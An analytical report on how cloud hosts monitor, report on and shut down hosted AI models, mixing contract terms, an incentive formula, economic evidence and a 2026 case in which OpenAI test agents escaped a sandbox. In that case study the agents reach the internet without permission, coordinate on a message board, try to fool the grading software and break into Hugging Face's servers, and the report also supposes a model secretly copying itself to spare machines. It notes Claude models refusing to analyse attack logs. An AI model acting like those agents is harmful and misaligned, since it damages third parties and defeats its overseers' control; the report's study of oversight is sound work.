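Anthropic introduced the 30-day records with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for its own service and for other companies' platforms. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that Anthropic did so because some attacks are spread over many requests, so a filter that checks one request at a time can miss them.

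At first, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Amazon has since dropped that arrangement. AWS now keeps the records itself, its own staff may review them, and it does not share the content with Anthropic. Anthropic requires this review but has to rely on Amazon to carry it out. If Claude did something alarming for a Bedrock customer, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, would be the only outside company with a record of it.

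Google logs more of customers' use of some rival models than of most of its own. It logs every prompt and response for Claude Fable and for OpenAI's GPT Astra. For most Gemini models, it logs prompts only after an automated classifier flags something suspicious, and customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separately signed contract, are exempt by default. Google logs more broadly for a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, but its staff may not read the logs of Master Agreement customers.

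Anthropic itself requires the 30-day records for Fable 5, and Google, as Gemini's developer, has other ways to study how Gemini behaves, so the rules need not reflect favouritism. They do show that a host can monitor another company's model closely when the developer wants it to.

Microsoft sells Claude on Foundry, but it can have a more limited view of Claude than of the models it hosts and manages itself. Claude runs on Azure hardware, but Microsoft says that Anthropic operates the model and is the data processor, the company that handles customers' data on their behalf. Anything that automatic safeguards flag can go to Anthropic's safety staff. For the models that Microsoft hosts and manages itself, Microsoft is the data processor.

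Providers designed most of this monitoring to catch customers who misuse a model, for instance to plan a cyberattack, but a model may also misbehave while working for a customer who has done nothing wrong. The logs would still be useful, because an AI agent's commands to other software are part of its output, but reviewers would have to look for misconduct by the model as well as by the user.

Customers also push for less monitoring. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the 30-day rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). AWS and Google offer some approved customers exemptions from retention.

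Encryption could further limit what the host can see. In confidential computing, a chip processes data inside a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how this can hide both a model's weights from the cloud company and users' prompts from the developer. The same technology can produce a signed record of which approved model and instructions are running. A host could use this record to confirm that it was running the approved version of Claude without learning anything about what Claude was doing.

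### The provider's own models

A provider that hosts its own models can see the most. Google can examine Gemini's weights, training data and internal test results as well as the machines it runs on, limited mainly by its privacy promises to customers. Amazon is in the same position with Nova, and SpaceX with Grok. If one of these models misbehaved for weeks, its owner could hardly claim it had no way to find out.

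Outsiders see much less, because they depend on what the company chooses to report. Heim and colleagues warn that when the provider and the developer are the same firm, or closely tied, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. An independent probe on the power cable would help, but only with questions such as whether a secret training run was under way.

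### The right to switch a model off

Providers' published terms give them broad powers to suspend service. AWS's customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, lets it suspend all or part of a customer's service as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else. AWS does not have to prove harm first. A model that was attacking other companies' computers would clearly pose such a risk.

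AWS can end the contract altogether for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can do so immediately if the problem behind a suspension cannot be fixed, or to comply with a government request.

When a customer's project breaks Google's rules, Google gives the customer a chance to fix the violation and suspends the project if the customer doesn't. ConductAtlas, a third-party record of such terms, lists the deadline as 24 hours. In a security emergency, Google may suspend a project without warning.

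A shutdown would probably cost the provider little legally. Under the AWS agreement, a customer still owes the fees it runs up during a suspension, although AWS may choose not to bill them. Neither side can claim lost profits from the other, and AWS's liability is generally capped at what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous 12 months. A customer that AWS cut off by mistake would therefore recover only part of its loss at best. A shutdown would mostly hurt the provider commercially, by damaging the relationship, lowering its share price and making other customers worry that they could be cut off too.

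These are standard terms, and a developer that spends billions of dollars a year negotiates its own terms. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have agreed to let a host cut them off without cause on 30 days' notice. Their contracts may also narrow the grounds for suspension, or require the host to consult them first.

How precisely a provider can shut off a model depends on the service. When Google suspends a project, every workload in it stops. On a rented cluster, the host can turn off machines or close the account, but it may not know which machines hold the misbehaving model. On its own platform, the provider can block a single model. Bedrock already rejects requests to Fable 5 from any account that has not agreed to human review, and AWS could presumably use similar controls to block all requests to the model. That would stop only the copies on Bedrock, and Claude would keep running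 on Google's platform, on Foundry and on the clusters that Anthropic rents.

A provider could find it harder to share evidence about a model than to switch the model off. AWS promises not to disclose a customer's content to any government or third party unless the law or a binding order requires it. Suppose an AWS engineer found evidence in a developer's files that a model was copying itself to other companies' servers. AWS could suspend the account the same day, but it might need the developer's consent or a court order before it could show the files to Google or a government agency. Billing records and chip readings may not count as content, so AWS might be freer to share those.

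Having the right to act does not commit a provider to using it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all published safety frameworks, which describe how they test AI models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find any. The February 2025 versions all focus on the company's own models. Amazon, for example, promises to apply safeguards before it deploys frontier models "developed by Amazon" that exceed its risk thresholds. None of the three frameworks appears to set a level of danger at which the company would stop hosting another developer's model. For a hosted Claude or GPT model, the provider relies on the developer's framework and on its own suspension terms and abuse policies, which apply to any customer.

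### SpaceX's claim to a right to reclaim compute

One host has publicly claimed the right to cut off a developer whose AI becomes dangerous. In May 2026, Anthropic took over the full capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then wrote on X that the company would supply AI developers who take the right steps for humanity. He also claimed the right to take the machines back if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*).

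Nobody has confirmed that the contract contains such a right. The press release did not mention it (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). Hajdari adds in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* that no threshold for harm has been stated, so Musk alone could decide what counts. Willison called it a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

The known exit terms are too slow for an emergency. In late May, Musk described SpaceX's compute deal with Anthropic as a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX's prospectus in June gave the initial period as three months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these statements with Anthropic's October filing. By then, the companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month under two agreements, which neither side can cancel before January 2027 and March 2027 respectively.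 Either side would then have to give 90 days' notice. If Claude began doing serious harm this month, SpaceX could not take back any chips through ordinary cancellation before April 2027. To act sooner, it would need a separate right to suspend service, or would have to break the contract and argue about it afterwards.

SpaceX has less to lose from a cut-off than most hosts. It told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers, or use it for its own models, because frontier computing was scarce. SpaceX was arguing that it shouldn't have to file the Anthropic agreements publicly, so it had a reason to play down its dependence on them. But the claim is plausible, and it fits the view that rent alone is a weak motive for leniency.

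Because Grok competes with Claude, the greater worry is that SpaceX might act too readily. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal. He later gave a purely commercial reason for wanting the machines back. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as saying that SpaceX might need them "if compute gets super tight". If SpaceX reclaimed Colossus during a chip shortage and cited harm to humanity, an outsider would have trouble telling whether the harm or the shortage was the real reason.

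SpaceX might have trouble judging the harm too. Colossus is a rented cluster, so unless Anthropic has agreed to unusual access, SpaceX sees chip use and network traffic but not what Claude writes. It would have to rely on news reports, complaints from victims or information from Anthropic. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years and thought the person in charge mattered more than the wording of any clause.

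Developers have good reason to resist a vague power to suspend service. They can protect themselves with a contract that lets the host do this only on narrow grounds, after notice and with evidence. But these terms would also slow down a host acting in good faith, particularly on a rented cluster, where evidence is hardest to get.

### When the host cannot see enough to decide

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model as a coding agent on a rented cluster, and the model secretly starts running extra copies of itself on spare machines there. The host would see idle chips become busy, as they do whenever an engineer starts a new job. The developer is already paying for all the machines, and the traffic stays inside the cluster, so even a host that had no stake in the developer and wanted to stop a rogue AI would probably notice nothing wrong. Detecting the copies depends far more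 on the developer's own monitoring than on who owns its shares.

If the same model instead misbehaves on Bedrock and Amazon holds 30 days of its outputs, Amazon could find the problem by examining them, but it decides how thoroughly to look. For Gemini or Nova, the host has everything it needs to investigate, so its motives matter most.

A host that cannot see inside a cluster may still receive a warning. The developer might ask for help, another company might report an attack coming from the host's addresses, or one of the host's engineers might find a strange process while repairing a server. The host then has to decide whether to believe the warning, how much to investigate, and whether to suspend the customer before it is certain, even though that customer pays it billions of dollars a year.

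## How does a financial stake change the decision to look, tell and shut down?

A host can lose money whether or not it shuts down a model over an uncertain warning. If Amazon stops a Claude model over a false warning, it loses some rent and Anthropic's shares fall. If it leaves the model running and the warning was true, people get hurt and the shares probably fall much further. Amazon's stake gives it a reason to avoid both mistakes, and which reason is stronger depends on the sums involved.

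### A formula for shutting down

The formula below is an illustration made for this report. Except for the value of the stake, the numbers are guesses chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. If it is real and the host does nothing, the AI model causes harm worth H. The host bears a share k of that harm through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and it also loses a fraction D of its stake W in the developer. If the host shuts the model down, it prevents the harm but gives up rent R. It also loses a smaller fraction d of its stake when the shutdown becomes public. A host that cares only about money shuts the model down when

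p(kH + DW) > R + dW

The left side is the expected loss from waiting and the right side is the loss from acting. Dividing one by the other gives the action threshold, the probability of real danger at which the host would stop the model:

p* = (R + dW) / (kH + DW)

Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $161 billion at the November offer price. Suppose the stake would lose 10% of its value after a public shutdown and 60% after a disaster. Suppose also that a shutdown would cost Amazon $1 billion in rent, about a month of the minimum payments Anthropic has promised it, and that a disaster would do $50 billion of harm, of which Amazon would bear 5%.

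In this case, a financial stake would make the host stop the model at a lower probability of danger. A host with no stake would lose $1 billion in rent by stopping the model and face $2.5 billion in harm by failing to act on a real danger, so it would stop the model at a 40% probability of danger. Amazon would lose $17.1 billion by stopping the model and $99.1 billion by failing to act on a real danger, so it would stop at about 17%.

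If the host bore half of the harm instead of a twentieth, then without a stake it would lose $25 billion in a disaster and would act once the chance of disaster reached 4%. With the stake, its threshold would be about 14%, so in this case the stake makes it slower to act.

Both results follow because the threshold is a weighted average of two ratios, R/kH (the threshold without a stake) and d/D (the loss of share value from a shutdown relative to the loss from a disaster). The second ratio is 10% divided by 60%, or about 17%, and its weight grows with the stake. A larger stake therefore moves every host's threshold closer to 17%, so a host that would otherwise have waited for stronger evidence acts sooner, and one that would have acted on weaker evidence waits longer.

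The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Case | Threshold with no stake | Threshold with a $161 billion stake |
|---|---|---|
| Host bears 5% of a $50 billion harm | 40% | 17% |
| Host bears 50% of it | 4% | 14% |
| Host bears 5% of a $1 trillion harm | 2% | 12% |
| As the first case, but lost rent is $10 billion | Never stops | 26% |
| As the first case, but a disaster costs only 20% of the stake | 40% | 49% |
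| As the first case, but the shutdown stays quiet (d = 1%) | 40% | 2.6% |

The trillion-dollar case is worrying because the stake distorts the decision most when the potential harm is greatest. A host with no shares would act on a 2% chance of such a disaster, while Amazon would wait until the chance reached 12%. That assumes Amazon could pay its 5% share of the harm, or $50 billion. No company can pay out more than it owns, so in a large enough catastrophe the share it pays, k, shrinks, and even a host without a stake becomes slow to act.

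The fourth case shows that rent alone can discourage a host from shutting down a dangerous model, even if the host owns no shares in the developer. If a shutdown would cost $10 billion in rent and the host expects to bear only $2.5 billion of the harm, an arm's-length host has no financial reason to stop the model, even when it is certain of the danger. The investor-host has one, because it also wants to protect the value of its shares.

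Even if Amazon sold nine tenths of its shares, its threshold would only rise from 17% to 21% in the first case and fall from 14% to about 8% in the second.

A host with no stake that bore the entire $50 billion harm would shut the model down once the probability of harm reached 2%. The public would want roughly the same threshold if lost rent were the only loss from a shutdown. Hospitals and businesses would also lose the use of the model, so the right threshold is somewhat higher, but 17% is probably still too high.

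### Stopping quietly

In the last row of the table, Amazon stops the model without the public finding out. It might call Anthropic, agree on a fix and describe the interruption as maintenance. If this costs only 1% of the stake, the threshold drops to about 2.6%, close to what the public would want.

So Amazon's stake makes it reluctant to shut down publicly but eager to do so quietly. Secrecy would save it about $14.5 billion, the difference between losing 10% of the stake and losing 1%. In this formula, a host with no stake saves nothing by secrecy. The stake therefore has its strongest effect on the decision to disclose.

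Acting without telling others may be good enough if the misbehaving copies are all in one cluster. Otherwise, it leaves other providers unwarned and keeps other developers from checking whether their own models have the same fault.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a shutdown prevents all of the harm, but a host can turn off only the copies on its own machines. If that prevented half of the harm, Amazon's threshold in the first case would double to about 35%. The formula also treats the decision as a single choice between running and stopping. A host can instead slow the model down, restrict its network access or wait a day for more evidence, though a day may be long enough for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

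More seriously, it takes the probability as given, but somebody at the host has to estimate that probability. People with an interest in the answer tend to read unclear evidence in their own favour. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests are psychologically unable to remain impartial. If Amazon's engineers put the danger at 20% and its executives persuade themselves that it is 10%, the two groups will be on opposite sides of a 17% threshold even though nobody has lied.

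Some people within a company may gain from silence while its shareholders lose. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant trading by insiders at firms that had withheld news of cyberattacks. Where state law clearly required managers to report attacks, they were less likely to trade on such news before disclosing it. The formula doesn't account for insiders' trading profits, executives' bonuses or the ordinary wish not to be responsible for a disaster.

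The calculation also leaves out rivalry, so it misses any customers Gemini would gain if Google suspended Claude. Nobody outside Alphabet can do it for Gemini itself, because Gemini has no market value to use for W.

Finally, the formula applies only after a warning has arrived. Most of the time the host has no warning and has to decide how hard to look for one.

### The decision to look

A stake at first seems to make looking far more attractive. In the first case, a 1% chance of real danger would be too low for Amazon to act on. But an investigation that reliably revealed the truth would be worth about $820 million to Amazon, because one time in a hundred it would replace a $99.1 billion loss with a $17.1 billion one. It would be worth only $15 million to a host without a stake.

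But investigations also find things that look bad but turn out to be harmless. If one in twenty investigations produced a false alarm that leaked and cut the value of Amazon's stake by 10%, the expected loss would be about $800 million, which would cancel almost all of the benefit.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) studies a closely related problem. Under strict liability, a company pays for its employees' wrongdoing however careful it was. This gives the company a mixed incentive to monitor its staff. Monitoring lowers its expected fines by deterring some offences, but raises them by making the government more likely to find out about the offences that still happen, since investigators can subpoena the company's records and employees may talk.

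In their example, a company's employees commit five offences if nobody monitors them, and the authorities have a one-in-five chance of detecting each. If the fine per offence is F, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, which is F. Monitoring cuts the offences to three but raises the chance of detection to one in two, so the company expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring, and is better off not looking. Raising the fine doesn't help, because both expected fines rise in proportion.

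Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend on whether the company looked. If a company escapes liability by monitoring properly, and the penalty for failing to monitor is twice what monitoring costs, it will monitor. This works only if courts can tell what proper monitoring is. It also lets a careful company avoid paying for harm that its business still causes, so they prefer a mixture in which penalties start high and a company that monitors, investigates and reports pays a reduced penalty.

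The theory fits Google and Gemini fairly well, since Google could be liable for its own product. Amazon may have little legal liability for what Anthropic's model does, but its stake can have a similar effect, because an investigation that uncovers a serious fault may cost Amazon $16 billion when the news gets out. This loss comes through the stock market and falls on all shareholders, whether or not they investigated.

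Finding a fault in an AI model may allow the developer to correct every copy, whereas catching one dishonest broker does not reform the others. This difference should make hosts more willing to look. If monitoring reduced the five offences to one instead of three, the expected fines would fall to half of F, and the company might well gain by monitoring. The size of this benefit depends on how reliably developers can fix the faults that hosts find, and their methods are imperfect.

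Arlen and Kraakman also describe a credibility problem. A brokerage can tape its dealers' calls, but the dealers may not know whether the tape is running or whether anyone will listen. The public has the same problem with AWS's 30-day records of Claude Fable's outputs, because outsiders can't tell how much of them AWS staff read.

Hiring an outside inspector may not solve this, because the company paying the inspector can privately encourage a lax inspection, even if the contract includes a reward for finding faults.

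### Auditors who depended on the plants they inspected

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when that payment changes. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a court had required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who took readings on three visits and sent a report to the state pollution regulator. Formal safeguards required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and put their licence at risk if they filed false reports.

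Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost around 40,000 rupees. So some auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported.

The trial covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years. They chose each plant's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid more to auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges'.

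Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. For particulates, a form of air pollution, they reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit and 73% as just within it (75% to 100% of the limit). When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution when the plant was not paying it, so the change was not due to better auditors joining the scheme. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

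This is strong evidence that a financial tie can corrupt reporting and that changing the tie can repair much of the damage. The trial couldn't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because every plant in the new system got all three. The researchers found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

The auditors owned no shares in the factories and only wanted to be hired again, for a fee of a few hundred dollars. They were more like an arm's-length host than an investor-host, which is one more reason to doubt that selling the shares would remove a host's conflict. The size of the customer may matter too. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed most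 where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Other features of the trial are harder to reproduce for AI. Pollution has a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement, so a college could catch an auditor lying. AI misbehavior has no comparable measure, and two honest reviewers might disagree about the same log. Gujarat's regulator also had enforcement power and used it, disconnecting the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. Truthful reports led to cleaner air because plants expected the regulator to act on them. A host's report about a dangerous model might go to an agency with no enforcement power, or to no agency at all.

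Amazon is also far more visible than a small audit firm in Surat, and a false report could damage it much more. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. The trial is better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size.

### The decision to tell

Economists have an argument for why companies would disclose bad news even when no law requires it. Suppose investors know that a company has just finished a report on some damage. If the company stays silent, they assume the worst, so a company with anything better to report gains by publishing. Only companies with the worst news then stay silent, so investors are right to assume the worst, and staying silent doesn't conceal the news from them.

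*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers still keep such news to themselves. One explanation is that investors often don't know whether a company has any news, so its silence might mean that it is hiding something or that it has nothing to hide. Investors therefore mark the shares down only by the chance that the company is hiding bad news, multiplied by how bad such news usually is.

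A financial stake can lead a company to disclose minor incidents and hide serious ones. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a silent company is concealing an incident, and concealed incidents cost $5 billion on average. Staying silent then lowers the company's value by $500 million. A company with a $200 million problem would lose less by announcing it and ending the suspicion, but one with a $5 billion problem saves $4.5 billion by staying silent, as long as nobody finds out.

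*Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, shows that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Hosting services differ in how much outsiders know about what the host receives. When Anthropic rents a cluster, its host sees so little that silence is unsurprising. On Bedrock, AWS publicly documents that it keeps Claude Fable's outputs, so it would find it harder to claim that it could not have known about a problem. But outsiders still wouldn't know whether those records contain anything alarming, so AWS's silence would look innocent unless victims or a journalist raised suspicion first.

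Dye's argument concerns information that affects a firm's share price but not its future earnings. News of a misbehaving model would probably also reduce earnings, through cancelled contracts and stricter regulation, giving the host another reason not to disclose it.

### What companies did about cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a good test of this because they are digital, often invisible to outsiders and embarrassing to announce. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47, an outsider revealed the attack after the company had known of it for at least two days and said nothing. In the other 86, outsiders found the attack and the company called it immaterial or did not respond.

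When companies disclosed attacks themselves, their shares fell by an average of 0.72% relative to the market over the following month. When outsiders exposed an attack that the company had kept quiet, the average fall was 3.56%. Other measures provide weaker evidence that the hidden attacks were worse. The hidden attacks scored 4.92 on a ten-point severity scale, against 4.32 for the disclosed ones. Companies' own estimates of the damage were about three times as high for the hidden attacks, but only 32 companies across the two groups gave an estimate, and the difference could be due to chance.

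Amir and colleagues then used Dye's theory to estimate how suspicious investors have to be before companies disclose an attack. Companies disclose losses up to some cut-off. If losses below the cut-off are spread evenly, the cut-off is twice the average disclosed loss of 0.72%, or 1.44%. Dividing the cut-off by the average hidden loss of 3.56% gives 40%. On this estimate, managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is at least a 40% chance that one has happened.

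The calculation assumes that losses are spread evenly and that the attacks outsiders uncovered are typical of hidden ones. Attacks that nobody uncovered are missing from the data. Part of the larger fall in share price could also come from investors punishing the concealment rather than reacting to the damage. Amir and colleagues tried to separate the two effects and still found that companies hid the more severe attacks.

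If the whole gap were punishment, getting caught would cost a company about five times as much as owning up. The company would still gain from silence whenever it put the chance of getting caught below about one in five. A host that stops a model inside a private cluster could easily think its chance of getting caught is lower than that.

The same two figures allow a very rough check on the earlier formula. The smaller fall is about a fifth of the larger, not far from the one-sixth ratio assumed for Amazon's losses in a shutdown and a disaster. The check is rough because the study compares two ways in which news of an attack came out, rather than preventing a disaster with suffering one, and because a retailer whose card numbers are stolen loses far less than 60% of its value.

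Companies that hid attacks had weaker internal controls and fewer stock analysts following them (about 10 on average, compared with 14 for companies that disclosed). Few firms receive as much attention as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so by that standard they should be among the more forthcoming. Their attackers may also reveal themselves, as thieves did when they published LinkedIn users' passwords. But a model that quietly runs extra copies of itself on rented machines would leave no victims with a reason to complain, unlike one that attacks other companies.

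This study is probably the most relevant evidence from other industries on a host's decision to tell. An important difference is that a company that suffered a cyberattack was protecting its own share price and avoiding lawsuits, while an investor-host would be deciding whether to reveal a fault in another company's product. Disclosure might embarrass the host less, but it would hold $161 billion of that company's shares.

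### Banks that sold their borrowers' bonds

The history of American banking gives the best evidence on the other side. Before 1933, a commercial bank could lend to a company and also sell that company's bonds to the public. Critics feared that a bank that privately knew a borrower was failing could sell the borrower's bonds to unsuspecting investors and have the borrower repay the bank with the money. Congress separated the two businesses in the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, partly for this reason.

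Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, checked whether the abuse had been common. According to *Banks in Capital Markets* (Drucker and Puri, 2006), they identified 121 pairs of industrial bonds issued during the first quarters of 1921 to 1929. In each pair, a commercial bank had sold one bond and an investment bank had sold the other. Investment banks did not generally make loans. The paired bonds had the same credit rating, similar size and maturity, and issue dates within six months of each other.

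By 1940, 23% of commercial banks' bonds had defaulted, compared with 32% of investment banks' bonds. Commercial banks' bonds should have defaulted more often if those banks had been dumping bad bonds on the public. The gap was wider when measured by value, about 11% compared with 28%. It was largest among the riskier bonds, where a bank's private knowledge would have been most useful for cheating.

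Kroszner and Rajan concluded that the public had not been fooled and seemed to have allowed for the conflict. Drucker and Puri review studies of the 1990s, after regulators had begun letting commercial banks back into securities underwriting, and also find little sign of abuse. The banks' inside knowledge apparently helped them vouch for good borrowers, and they had a reputation to protect.

A bank that lends to a company has a claim on it but doesn't own part of it. An investment bank is more like an investor-host when it owns part of a company through a venture capital arm and also runs the company's initial public offering. *Conflict of Interest in the Issuance of Public Securities* (Gompers and Lerner, 1998) found that these offerings did at least as well as others, and that investors expected the conflict and allowed for it.

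These results are a serious objection to the idea that a financial tie must lead to bad judgement. An investor-host may know its developer better than an outsider would. Amazon, for example, may notice trouble at Anthropic partly because it follows the company closely. The formula also supports this objection when the host would bear little of the harm directly.

But bond buyers knew the bank might have a conflict, and they could refuse to buy or offer a lower price. A bank that cheated them would have found its next bonds harder to sell. *Organization Structure and Credibility* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1995) found evidence that banks got better prices when they reduced the conflict by keeping their bond-selling separate from their lending.

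The people a rogue AI might harm have no such protection. They may not be customers of Amazon or Anthropic, and they can't pay less or refuse to buy. They are like the people living near a factory in Gujarat, who breathed its smoke while the factory paid the auditor. Bondholders also learned within a few years which bonds had failed, whereas a host's decision to ignore a warning might never come to light. So the reassuring evidence from banking applies best to a host's business customers, who can move to another cloud if they learn that it hid a danger from them, and only weakly to everyone else.

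Averages are also less reassuring when there are few hosts. Drucker and Puri note that the 1933 Senate investigation had concentrated on two banks whose bonds failed significantly more often than other banks' bonds. The Senate was wrong to treat those two banks as typical. But a bond buyer in the 1920s could spread money across many sellers, whereas Claude and ChatGPT each run on the machines of a handful of companies, and a dangerous model can keep running if just one host ignores the danger.

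## Who noticed, reported and stopped the misbehaving models of 2026?

In 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly took unauthorised actions on other people's computers. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a test of whether a company will promptly notice, report and stop a misbehaving model. Enough dates are public to estimate the delays in five of them.

All five incidents involved AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by running commands and visiting websites. The developers ran the agents themselves, for training or testing, so the incidents are much better evidence about developers than about the companies that rent computers to them.

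### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, was a set of about 900 exercises in exploiting software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a closed environment intended to keep the agents off the internet, and turned off some of the agents' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities.

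According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one small part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of servers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggests that they were mainly looking for a way to fool the software that marked the exercises. About 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

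Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It tried to analyse the attack logs with two of Anthropic's Claude models, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

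On 16 July, Hugging Face published a notice about the attack. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement but still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company added a detailed timeline on 27 July and later corrected several points, including how long the attack had lasted.

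OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attack had exposed its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems, with no obvious link to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them, and its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

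By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for eight days. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, the announcement described how OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face's team detected and stopped it on their own servers, and the two teams then made contact. Each part is accurate, but a reader could easily miss that Hugging Face had noticed about a week earlier.

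OpenAI took even longer to stop the models completely. It blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and had shut down all known work involving that family of research models by 23 July. It halted all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. OpenAI wanted to stop the models and controlled the systems they ran on, but it still needed nine days to find every version in use.

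### Earlier warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before July. Agents began leaving each other notes in mid-May, during training, and by 26 May some had gained internet access through a flaw in the same system. Around that time, an internal team noticed both an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. This is the clearest decision in the record about whether to shut agents down. Staff had good evidence of misbehaviour, and apparently the means to end it, but let the agents continue. They may have thought that agents in a hacking test were expected to scan networks.

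The agents' activity then grew until it crashed the storage system on 4 July. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of the system. The responders took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not then know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate.

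### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

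OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later. That period excluded the May warnings and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation of the incident, and any similar earlier incidents. The researchers could describe what the agents did, but they had no mandate to ask why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June or who else at OpenAI knew.

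Those omitted questions matter most for judging a conflict of interest. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company that built the model "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". This resembles the old audit system in Gujarat, where each factory chose its own inspector, although the investigators in the OpenAI case were not competing for a fee.

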